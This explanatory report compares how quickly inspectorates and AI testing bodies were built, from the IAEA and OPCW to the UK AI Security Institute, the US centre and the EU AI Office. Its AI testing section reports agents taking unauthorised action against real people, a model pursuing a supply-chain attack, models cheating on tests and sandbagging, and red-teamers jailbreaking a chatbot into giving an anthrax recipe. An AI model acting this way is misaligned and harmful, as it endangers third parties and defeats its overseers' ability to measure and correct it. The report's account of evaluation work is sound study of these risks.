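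The drafters could work this fast because, although they consulted widely, they did not need national standards bodies to vote on the text. The code also has a weaker legal effect. Companies may rely on it to show that they comply, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity, so they have less protection if the AI Office disagrees. The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal decision called an implementing act.

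A code would be harder to write for high-risk systems, which come from far more companies and have very different uses. Alternatively, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which do give a presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

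### Was it right to postpone the rules?

On 2 August 2026, companies had no harmonised standards for the AI Act. If the rules had applied that day, companies would have had to devise their own tests and perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted standards and practical guidance before the rules applied. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

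Opponents of the delay could reply that harmonised standards are voluntary, so compliance is possible without them. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and other public interest groups disputed the need for it. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. It therefore estimated what companies would save but made no similar estimate of the harm to people whom an unregulated system might wrongly reject for a job.

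Some effects of the postponement will outlast the new deadlines. A company can generally keep selling a system it put on the market before the relevant date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies now have another 12 to 16 months to launch systems that qualify for this exemption.

Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that the rules will bind, and those companies gain time when a standard is late. This has led to suspicion that the EU rewarded delay. There is no good evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and the deadlines were short enough to explain why the committee missed them. But the Commission's original proposal would have strengthened the incentive to stall. It would have applied the rules six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and no later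 than the dates that eventually became law. Telecommunications groups wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for fixed dates, and legislators agreed.

When rules apply from a fixed date, companies gain nothing from a late standard unless they expect another postponement. They have some reason to expect one, since the EU has delayed both the radio equipment rules and the AI rules. A postponement was reasonable in 2026, when companies had no standards and many national authorities were not ready. The Commission could make another less likely by drafting common specifications for accuracy and robustness now, so that companies have something to follow in December 2027 even if the standards committee is late again.

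## Treaty inspectorates: the IAEA and the OPCW

The EU can set one date for a regulation to apply in all 27 member states, but a treaty binds only the governments that agree to it. International inspectors can usually enter a country only on terms its government has accepted. The IAEA carried out its first inspection more than eight years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began inspecting within five weeks of opening, but governments had spent more than ten years negotiating its treaty and another four bringing it into force.

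### From signature to inspection

Governments first negotiate a text, often under rules that let any one of them block it. They then sign it, which usually means only that they intend to join. A state is bound once it ratifies the treaty, and many governments need their parliament's consent to do so. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force 180 days after the 65th ratification.

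Even then, the government has more to do before inspectors can enter a factory. It may need a national law that makes private companies report their activities and admit inspectors. It also has to declare what it possesses, and often has to agree with the inspectorate on how visits will work, including where in each plant inspectors may take measurements.

These later stages can take years even in friendly countries. Five members of Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in April 1973. Some then had to change their laws, and the agreement took effect only in February 1977. The last important disputes over individual plants ended in March 1979, according to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and worked for the agency until 1981, so he knew its early history first-hand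 but was not a neutral observer.

Other governments missed their deadlines. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gives a state without nuclear weapons 18 months after joining to bring an inspection agreement into force. At the end of 1996, 63 such states had no agreement, and some were more than 20 years late. Most had nothing significant to inspect, but North Korea, which was building reactors, took more than six years to bring its agreement into force.

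### The IAEA's slow start

The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada publicly proposed nuclear safeguards in November 1945 (Fischer 2007). *Safeguards* are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that can show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Cold War ended the first attempts to agree on them. On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in a speech to the United Nations. He hoped it would reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither country had enough for a decisive surprise attack. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, by 1957 none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for the agency was likely to begin soon.

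By then, governments had built the agency anyway. Delegates from 81 countries approved its statute in October 1956, and a preparatory commission of 18 states began work the day the statute opened for signature. The commission's staff worked seven days a week on a budget, a work programme and an agreement with Austria, the host country. They copied the rules of older UN bodies where they could. The IAEA came into existence on 29 July 1957 (Borchers, *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*) and held its first general conference that October.

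The commission had prepared an organisation in less than a year, but it had done very little about inspections, because governments disagreed about what inspectors should be allowed to see. In June 1958 India proposed that the agency do without a safeguards division for the time being. The Soviet Union supported India, but the IAEA's board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to six. The following month the agency appointed the division's first employee, a Canadian physicist.

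The United States also weakened the agency it had proposed. In 1958 it agreed that Euratom would check how its members used American nuclear supplies, which kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for about two decades. The IAEA's American head, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower, but the administration cared more about European unity. The Soviet Union, which particularly wanted inspectors in West Germany, now had no reason to help an agency that couldn't send them there.

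In January 1961 the board finally approved general safeguards rules, but only for small reactors. Separate rules for inspectors followed in June. They entitled a government to reject an inspector, receive at least a week's notice, and choose the inspector's route through the country. The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway. The IAEA didn't hold its first training course for inspectors until 1969.

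In June 1963 the Soviet Union suddenly began to support safeguards. Fischer thinks its main reason was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme, though relations with the United States had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis. A working group then rewrote the rules within a year, and by 1968 they covered reactors of every size, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. The speed of this work suggests that political disagreement had caused much of the earlier delay. Grumm, a former head of IAEA safeguards, recalls that the agency also gained more to inspect because the United States began handing over its right to check the nuclear equipment it had exported.

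### Counting what governments declare

The NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970. States that joined without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to place all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards. Until then, the IAEA had mostly inspected individual plants or shipments. The agency now needed a model agreement covering a country's whole nuclear industry, and a committee open to all its members wrote one in nine months.

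Under this model, a government reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors find 109.8 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 0.2 kg is a measurement error or a theft.

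The method works less well in very large plants. In a 1967 trial at a reprocessing plant in New York State, inspectors accounted for at least 99.7% of the material. An error of 0.3% in a plant that handled three tonnes of plutonium would be 9 kg, slightly more than the 8 kg the IAEA assumes a country needs for its first bomb.

The model agreement also limited where inspectors could go. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan wanted to protect their nuclear companies, and the Euratom states won a rule that confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it thought a government's information was inadequate, but for two decades it never used this power to visit an undeclared site.

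The agency grew quickly after the treaty. Its total staff rose from 424 in 1959 to 1,081 in 1970 and 1,756 in 1983. By the early 1980s it was applying safeguards in 54 states, according to the IAEA Bulletin. *Field experience of safeguards inspectors* (1981) attributes the change in the safeguards department's work mainly to the NPT. Schuricht and Larrimore wrote that safeguards had reached "a stage of early maturity" as they entered their fourth decade, when Iraq had already been running a secret nuclear weapons programme for several years.

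### How inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Iraq's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972. In the years before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year to check the fuel for two research reactors. The centre had more than 80 other structures, and a high bank of earth hid many of them from the area the inspectors visited. These structures housed important parts of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but inspectors had no right to enter them on a routine visit because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there.

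Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which had apparently begun in 1981, employed thousands of people. Its scientists tried three ways of enriching uranium and worked on the design of a bomb. They used material that Iraq had never declared, so the IAEA was correct when it verified that Iraq had not diverted any significant amount of its declared material.

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council told Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and asked the IAEA to find and remove it. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice. They began work on 15 May, and the United States told them which sites to look at. In June they saw Iraqis loading parts of enrichment machines onto lorries. In September Iraqi officials trapped a team of inspectors in a car park for four days because the team refused to hand over documents. By the end of October the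 inspectors had identified all three of Iraq's enrichment methods and found proof that it had worked on designing a bomb.

The IAEA missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme for about ten years, then uncovered its main elements in less than six months. Its staff could clearly do the work once they had better information and access. But this is a poor guide to what inspectors can achieve elsewhere, since Iraq had just lost a war and few other governments would grant such access.

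Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission that dealt with Iraq's other weapons, thought Iraq could have had enough material for one nuclear device within 12 to 18 months. In April 1992, weapons designers from four nuclear powers concluded that Iraq had been at least three years from a crude weapon. The two estimates are compatible, because a country also has to turn the material into a working bomb.

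Safeguards on the declared material also had a weakness. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had planned to seize the highly enriched uranium in the fuel of its two research reactors immediately after an IAEA visit and build a single bomb. The IAEA had based the frequency of its visits on the amount in each reactor separately, although the two together held enough for a weapon. Visits every three months instead of every six would have halved the time Iraq had before inspectors noticed.

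Critics said that, without the war, the IAEA might have learned of the programme only when Iraq revealed a bomb. Fischer considers this too harsh, but agrees that the agency needed a fundamental review. Governments share the blame, since they had restricted the agency's routine access and kept their intelligence to themselves. But the IAEA never used its power to ask for a special inspection.

### North Korea and the Additional Protocol

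In July 1991 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, told the board that inectors could find secret nuclear work if they had intelligence about suspicious sites, a right to visit them at short notice and the support of the Security Council. North Korea tested this claim in May 1992, when it declared less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated the plutonium in a single operation. IAEA laboratory analysis showed that there had been several. American satellite pictures also showed two probable waste stores that North Korea had not declared.

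Blix asked for a special inspection, and the board gave North Korea three months to comply. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear programme, but the deal postponed inspection of the two sites for at least five years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA had become much better at finding violations, but it couldn't make a government correct them.

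In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called "Programme 93 + 2", named for the two years it was supposed to take. It took almost four. The agency could use some new methods under its existing powers, such as testing dust and water for traces of nuclear work, but others needed new legal authority. A committee met 55 times to negotiate the text granting that authority, partly because several EU countries worried about commercial secrets and about burdens that nuclear-armed states would escape.

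The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997. Governments that accept it must give the agency much more information and let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site. They must also open certain factories that hold no nuclear material, such as those that make parts for enrichment plants. The protocol binds only states that agree to it, but more than 140 have brought one into force.

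| Event | Date | Years after Eisenhower's speech |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA holds its first general conference | October 1957 | Almost 4 |
| The board approves general safeguards rules | January 1961 | 7 |
| Inspectors make their first visit | 1962 | 8 to 9 |
| The board approves a model for whole countries | 1971 | 17 |
| Analysis exposes a false plutonium declaration | 1992 | About 39 |
| The board approves the Additional Protocol | May 1997 | 43 |

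The IAEA could check declared material reasonably well by the 1970s, but it did not develop a serious capacity to find what governments were hiding until the 1990s. Experience alone would not have given it that capacity, because inspectors also needed different information and access.

The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 3,011 inspections and similar visits that year. In 183 cases, inspectors used their wider access rights, which require at most 24 hours' notice and sometimes only two hours'. In 2023, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Borchers puts the number of inspectors at 350, which gives an average of roughly 40 days a year on site for each.

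Inspectors can also lose access they already have. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many facilities undamaged by the military attacks in June, but that full inspections had not resumed.

### How the OPCW prepared before its treaty took effect

Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began detailed work on a chemical weapons ban in 1980. One of the hardest questions was whether inspectors could demand to visit any site at short notice. The Soviet Union accepted such inspections in principle in 1987. From the late 1980s, governments ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants and military bases to learn what inspectors would need to see and how companies could protect their trade secrets. The negotiators finished the text in 1992, and it opened for signature on 13 January 1993. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*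 (1997) calls the convention the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated.

The treaty contained detailed inspection rules, so the OPCW didn't have to spend its first years arguing about them as the IAEA had. A preparatory commission met in The Hague on 8 February 1993, less than four weeks after the signing, according to Stock, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. But nobody knew when the treaty would take effect. It could have taken effect as early as January 1995, but the required 65th state did not ratify it until 31 October 1996, so it took effect on 29 April 1997.

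The commission dealt with this uncertainty by dividing its work into two phases. In the first, while it waited for ratifications, it employed a core staff of up to 123. The second, which included the expensive work and another 106 posts, would start only when the commission knew that the treaty would take effect in 180 days. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997), the first phase cost 115.5 million guilders over more than four years, and the second had a budget of 30.4 million.

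The core staff used the time to write technical requirements for equipment, plan the training and prepare a laboratory, which opened in September 1996. By April 1997 the commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment. An OPCW index of the commission's documents shows that it had also settled the terms of appointment for trainee inspectors before the final ratification.

In January 1997, 148 trainees began a specialised course, which gave them almost four months of training before the treaty took effect. In early June, inspectors visited a plant in Utah where the US Army was destroying chemical weapons. If the commission had waited for the treaty to take effect before starting the course, the first inspections would probably have come several months later. The 180-day wait was just long enough for the commission to start the training early without paying trainees during the years of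 uncertainty.

The commission, which took every decision by consensus, also left the new organisation a long list of unresolved questions. In mid-April 1997 it had filled only 175 of its 229 authorised posts, not counting the trainees, and 97 governments still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders for the second phase. Kelle's *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* lists the unresolved questions among the main business of the first conference of member states that May. The Arms Control Association reported that the conference approved a budget of nearly $45 million for 1997, two-thirds of it for verification.

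A second training programme opened in January 1998, and by July the OPCW had announced an "exponential increase" in its number of inspectors. Prabhakar Menon, the first chair of its executive council, told the Stanley Center that much of the detailed work of setting up the organisation had happened before the treaty took effect.

Which inspectorate was quicker to build depends on the starting point. The IAEA carried out its first inspection almost five years after it opened, and the OPCW about one month after it opened. But from the start of serious discussions to the first inspection, the IAEA took less than nine years and the OPCW about 17. Before the chemical weapons treaty was signed, its negotiators settled many of the questions that the IAEA's founders had left for later. This gave the OPCW a stronger start, but it meant there were no inspections under the treaty in the meantime.

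### Late declarations and unpaid bills

The OPCW could train inspectors early, but inspections also depended on governments being prepared. Members had 30 days to declare their chemical weapons and relevant factories, and many were late. The United States declared its weapons promptly, but Congress didn't pass a law covering private companies until October 1998, and the detailed regulations took another 14 months. Inspectors first visited an American chemical company in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. They had already been visiting German and Japanese companies. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, didn't ratify the treaty until November 1997.

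By 2001 the OPCW was also short of money. Countries with chemical weapons were often late in repaying it for inspections of their weapons sites, some members paid their ordinary contributions late, and the budget had not kept up with rising costs. The OPCW had to cancel many planned inspections even though it had trained inspectors to carry them out.

The United States accused the first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil, of mismanagement and confrontational behaviour. In April 2002 member states voted 48 to seven to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. The OPCW's financial problems were real, but Bustani said he was removed because he had been trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which could have undermined the American case for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled his dismissal improper.

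### Syria and the last declared weapons

The advantage of having a trained inspectorate became clear in 2013. On 21 August a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the treaty on 14 September. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. Within another month, Syria had put its declared production equipment out of use under their supervision. By June 2014, ships had taken the last of its declared chemicals abroad for destruction.

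No new organisation could have done this so quickly. The OPCW already had inspectors, equipment, a laboratory and 16 years of experience. Syria admitted the inspectors because of the threat of force and Russian pressure. Inspectors later found gaps in Syria's declaration, and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. As in Iraq, the inspectors could deal effectively with what the government declared but had much more trouble with what it hid.

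The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW then confirmed that all the stockpiles its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total, had been destroyed. The treaty had originally allowed ten years for destruction, but it took 26. The main causes of delay were the cost of destroying the weapons safely, technical problems and local opposition to incinerators, and more inspectors could not have solved any of these.

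### Monitoring without a treaty in force, and a treaty without inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China, Russia and India, are not currently parties. Its preparatory commission, which was meant to be temporary, has therefore existed for 30 years.

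The commission has nevertheless built around 300 of the 337 stations and laboratories planned for its monitoring network. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The commission could begin work because governments were willing to pay for and host the stations without waiting for the treaty to take effect. But it can't send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty is in force.

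The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no inspectorate. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. A small support unit in Geneva now helps members exchange information but can't inspect them.

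| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | July 1968 | March 1970 | IAEA inspectors |
| Biological weapons | April 1972 | March 1975 | No inspectorate |
| Chemical weapons | January 1993 | April 1997 | OPCW inspectors |
| Nuclear test ban | September 1996 | Not yet | A monitoring network, without on-site inspections |

The biological treaty entered into force in less than three years, partly because its members didn't have to agree on inspections. Half a century later, it still has none. This is a reason not to sign a simple ban in the hope of adding inspectors later, though a treaty that required inspections in 1972 might never have been signed. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect. A laboratory can grow the same organism for a vaccine or a weapon, and a tiny sample can be multiplied, so an inspector learns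 much less from counting material there than in a nuclear plant.

### What exists for AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 expert members. They review research on the opportunities and risks of AI and report to governments every year. Their reports may help governments agree on the facts, but the panel can't demand information from a company or visit a data centre. National AI institutes also cooperate through an international network, which has no inspection powers either.

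On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is still a proposal. G20 leaders could adopt a political declaration quickly because it would not need ratification, but it would not give foreign inspectors a legal right to enter any site.

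If governments wanted such a right, they could follow the chemical weapons example and pay a small staff to design inspections and run trials while diplomats negotiated. They would also have to decide what each country must declare. The IAEA can weigh plutonium and the OPCW can test a chemical sample, but a trained AI model is a computer file that can be copied in secret. Large data centres are easier to find and count, but inspectors would still need a way to work out what the computers inside were doing.

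## Government AI testing bodies since 2023

Several governments now employ people who can examine AI models, though no treaty inspector can yet do so. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first test results just under 13 months after the government decided to create it, without waiting for a new law. The American equivalent also took about a year to publish its first test. Neither body can give orders to companies, unlike the European Union's AI Office, which received its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

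### What a testing body needs

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but a government needs access from the developer to test it earlier. A tester who can only type questions and read the answers learns much less than one who can also switch off the model's safeguards or study how they work. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with AISI and the US centre to strengthen their safeguards. Accounts differ on how much access AISI has. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that companies don't tell AISI's researchers how they train their best models, while AISI describes its access to the companies' development methods as privileged.

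Testing also takes a lot of computing power, because a model may fail at a task many times and then succeed. If each attempt is independent and all *n* attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 26% after ten failures and about 3% after 100. Running 100 attempts is expensive when each one is a long simulated attack on a company's network. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that rising computing costs and frequent new models were putting pressure on evaluators.

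The tests have to run in a secure environment. In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on). In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

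A government can buy secure rooms and computers, but good test methods are harder to get. Few people can devise them, and once a model passes a test every time, that test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous.

### How a pre-release test works

The developer gives the testers a late version of the model before public release, and the testers choose which dangers to look for. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) listed four areas for AISI's first programme: help with chemical, biological and computer attacks; effects on individuals and society; the ability to act without supervision; and the strength of the model's safeguards.

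To measure hacking ability, testers can build a *cyber range*, a simulated network for the model to attack. They give the model software tools, run it repeatedly and record how far it gets. Comparing the model with a person helps to interpret the score. For example, one of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards in these tests because a refusal could look like a lack of ability.

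A *red team* then attacks the safeguards. The Star describes AISI staff asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used software to send it thousands of questions until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT.

The testers also have to read records of what the model did, because a score can overstate or understate its ability. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. It has also studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. Finally, the testers send their findings to the developer, which may fix the faults and let them test the model again, though AISI can't require it to do either.

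### From one researcher to more than 100

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June and found that the science department had one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had more than 50 years of such experience combined.

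| Event | Date | Months since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak announces the taskforce | 24 April 2023 | 0 |
| Hogarth starts work | June 2023 | 2 |
| First team of researchers in place | By 7 September 2023 | 4 to 5 |
| Staff demonstrate risks at the Bletchley Park summit | 1 November 2023 | 6 |
| Testing of unreleased models under way | By 5 February 2024 | 9 |
| First published results, on models already on sale | 20 May 2024 | 13 |
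| First joint pre-release test with the US institute published | 19 November 2024 | 19 |
| More than 30 models tested | December 2025 | 32 |

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the November 2023 summit. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 in May, when its first published results showed that even basic tricks could defeat the safeguards on the models it tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By around the end of 2025, it claimed to have more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The Star put its total staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, so the institute's figure may be too high or the newspaper's may be out of date. In October 2026, the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

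Outsiders could see little of the AI Security Institute's early work. The institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that until then it had mainly shared its results with government and AI companies.

### Why Britain could move quickly

The taskforce needed no statute because it only tested and advised. It was part of an existing department and followed the ordinary rules on spending and conflicts of interest. Its advantage was political backing. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary, and the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. The summit also served as a deadline.

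The taskforce borrowed people instead of waiting to recruit a full permanent staff. Yarin Gal became a research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped for about six months before returning to university work. Outside groups such as ARC Evals, which later became METR, helped assess risks before the summit. The taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023 (Hogarth, 2023) and more than 20 by the following February.

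Hogarth said the hardest part was persuading leading researchers to join the taskforce, Computer Weekly reported. He thought it could compete with companies on its mission but not on pay. Many who joined turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

Voluntary access to companies' models was the most important shortcut. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised it by September 2023, and nine companies agreed at the summit to let governments test new models before and after release. A law giving AISI the same right might have taken years, but a company can withdraw a voluntary offer. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without letting AISI test it first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that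 this was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports the government's reply that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The missed model shows that AISI's access depends on the wishes of companies, and perhaps of the American government, though one case doesn't show that the arrangement has failed. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*), but the Labour government had not introduced them by early December 2026. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments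 were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### What AISI can do now

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

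On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy had stronger security than the first range and no deliberately planted way in. However, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that they would always succeed against a real company.

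AISI's staff are good at measuring what a model can do but less good at predicting how soon the next one will be more capable. In under eight months, AISI replaced a test that had become too easy for models with one that could distinguish between two generations of them, which is good evidence of technical skill. But AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

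AISI also has some influence over products. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse and led to fixes. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, told the *New York Times* that companies try to repair the faults his team finds and then report back. For a testing body, this is the equivalent of a company obeying a regulator's order, and AISI had reached that point within about two and a half years. But the evidence comes from AISI and the companies, and both benefit from describing the partnership as a success.

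AISI is less able to show that a model is safe. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Hiring more testers would not solve this unless researchers also found better methods.

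### The American centre

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. Its first director took over in February 2024. In April it agreed to test models jointly with Britain's AISI, and in July it published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of AI models. The two institutes published results from their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

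The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the second half of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". It still tests advanced models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). If it employed 100 specialists, it would have $100,000 for each to cover salary, computing and all other expenses.

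CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired and dismissed one within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. ABC News reported in November that the head of the centre's parent institute had been acting director since then. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. But it was still doing technical work that summer, when AISI published their joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

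The White House has meanwhile taken more control. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians will alter or suppress findings to protect the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Published reports would help outsiders judge who is right, but the administration has also declined to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

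Congress may give the centre a firmer basis by establishing it in law. On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved Representative Obernolte's bill to do this, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but it had not decided how large the centre should be. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the funding insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

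The US government has acted forcefully against a developer without using the centre's powers. In June it used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objected that export controls were a poor tool because they stopped allied governments from using the models to defend their networks. But the government already had the power to impose them, and an executive order signed earlier that month had given it no way to stop a release.

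### The EU AI Office

The European Commission decided in January 2024 to create its AI Office, and the decision took effect in February. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists. The office had to implement the AI Act, and much of its early work was legal, such as organising the code of practice for general-purpose models.

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

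The European Commission's first known uses of its powers under the EU AI Act were requests for information. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had not announced any fine or order against a model.

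An open letter from three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to go further and develop the capacity to check developers' claims, for example about how much computing power they use, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. This is a serious weakness, since the AI Office can compel an answer but also needs people who can tell whether it is true. The EU's legal powers haven't always given it early access to models. The Irish Times reported in June that the Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, two months after AISI published its findings on Mythos.

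### The other institutes

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Singapore and other countries have formed similar bodies. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a Japanese one in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. In September 2024 it published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. Like AISI, it started quickly because it joined an existing organisation and took on no power to license or forbid anything.

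An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. At the end of 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested AI agents together to compare methods, and they met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. The network can't make a developer cooperate, but it can save new institutes time. AISI has published Inspect, its software for running tests, so an institute in another country doesn't have to write its own. That institute still has to hire people who can use Inspect and interpret the results.

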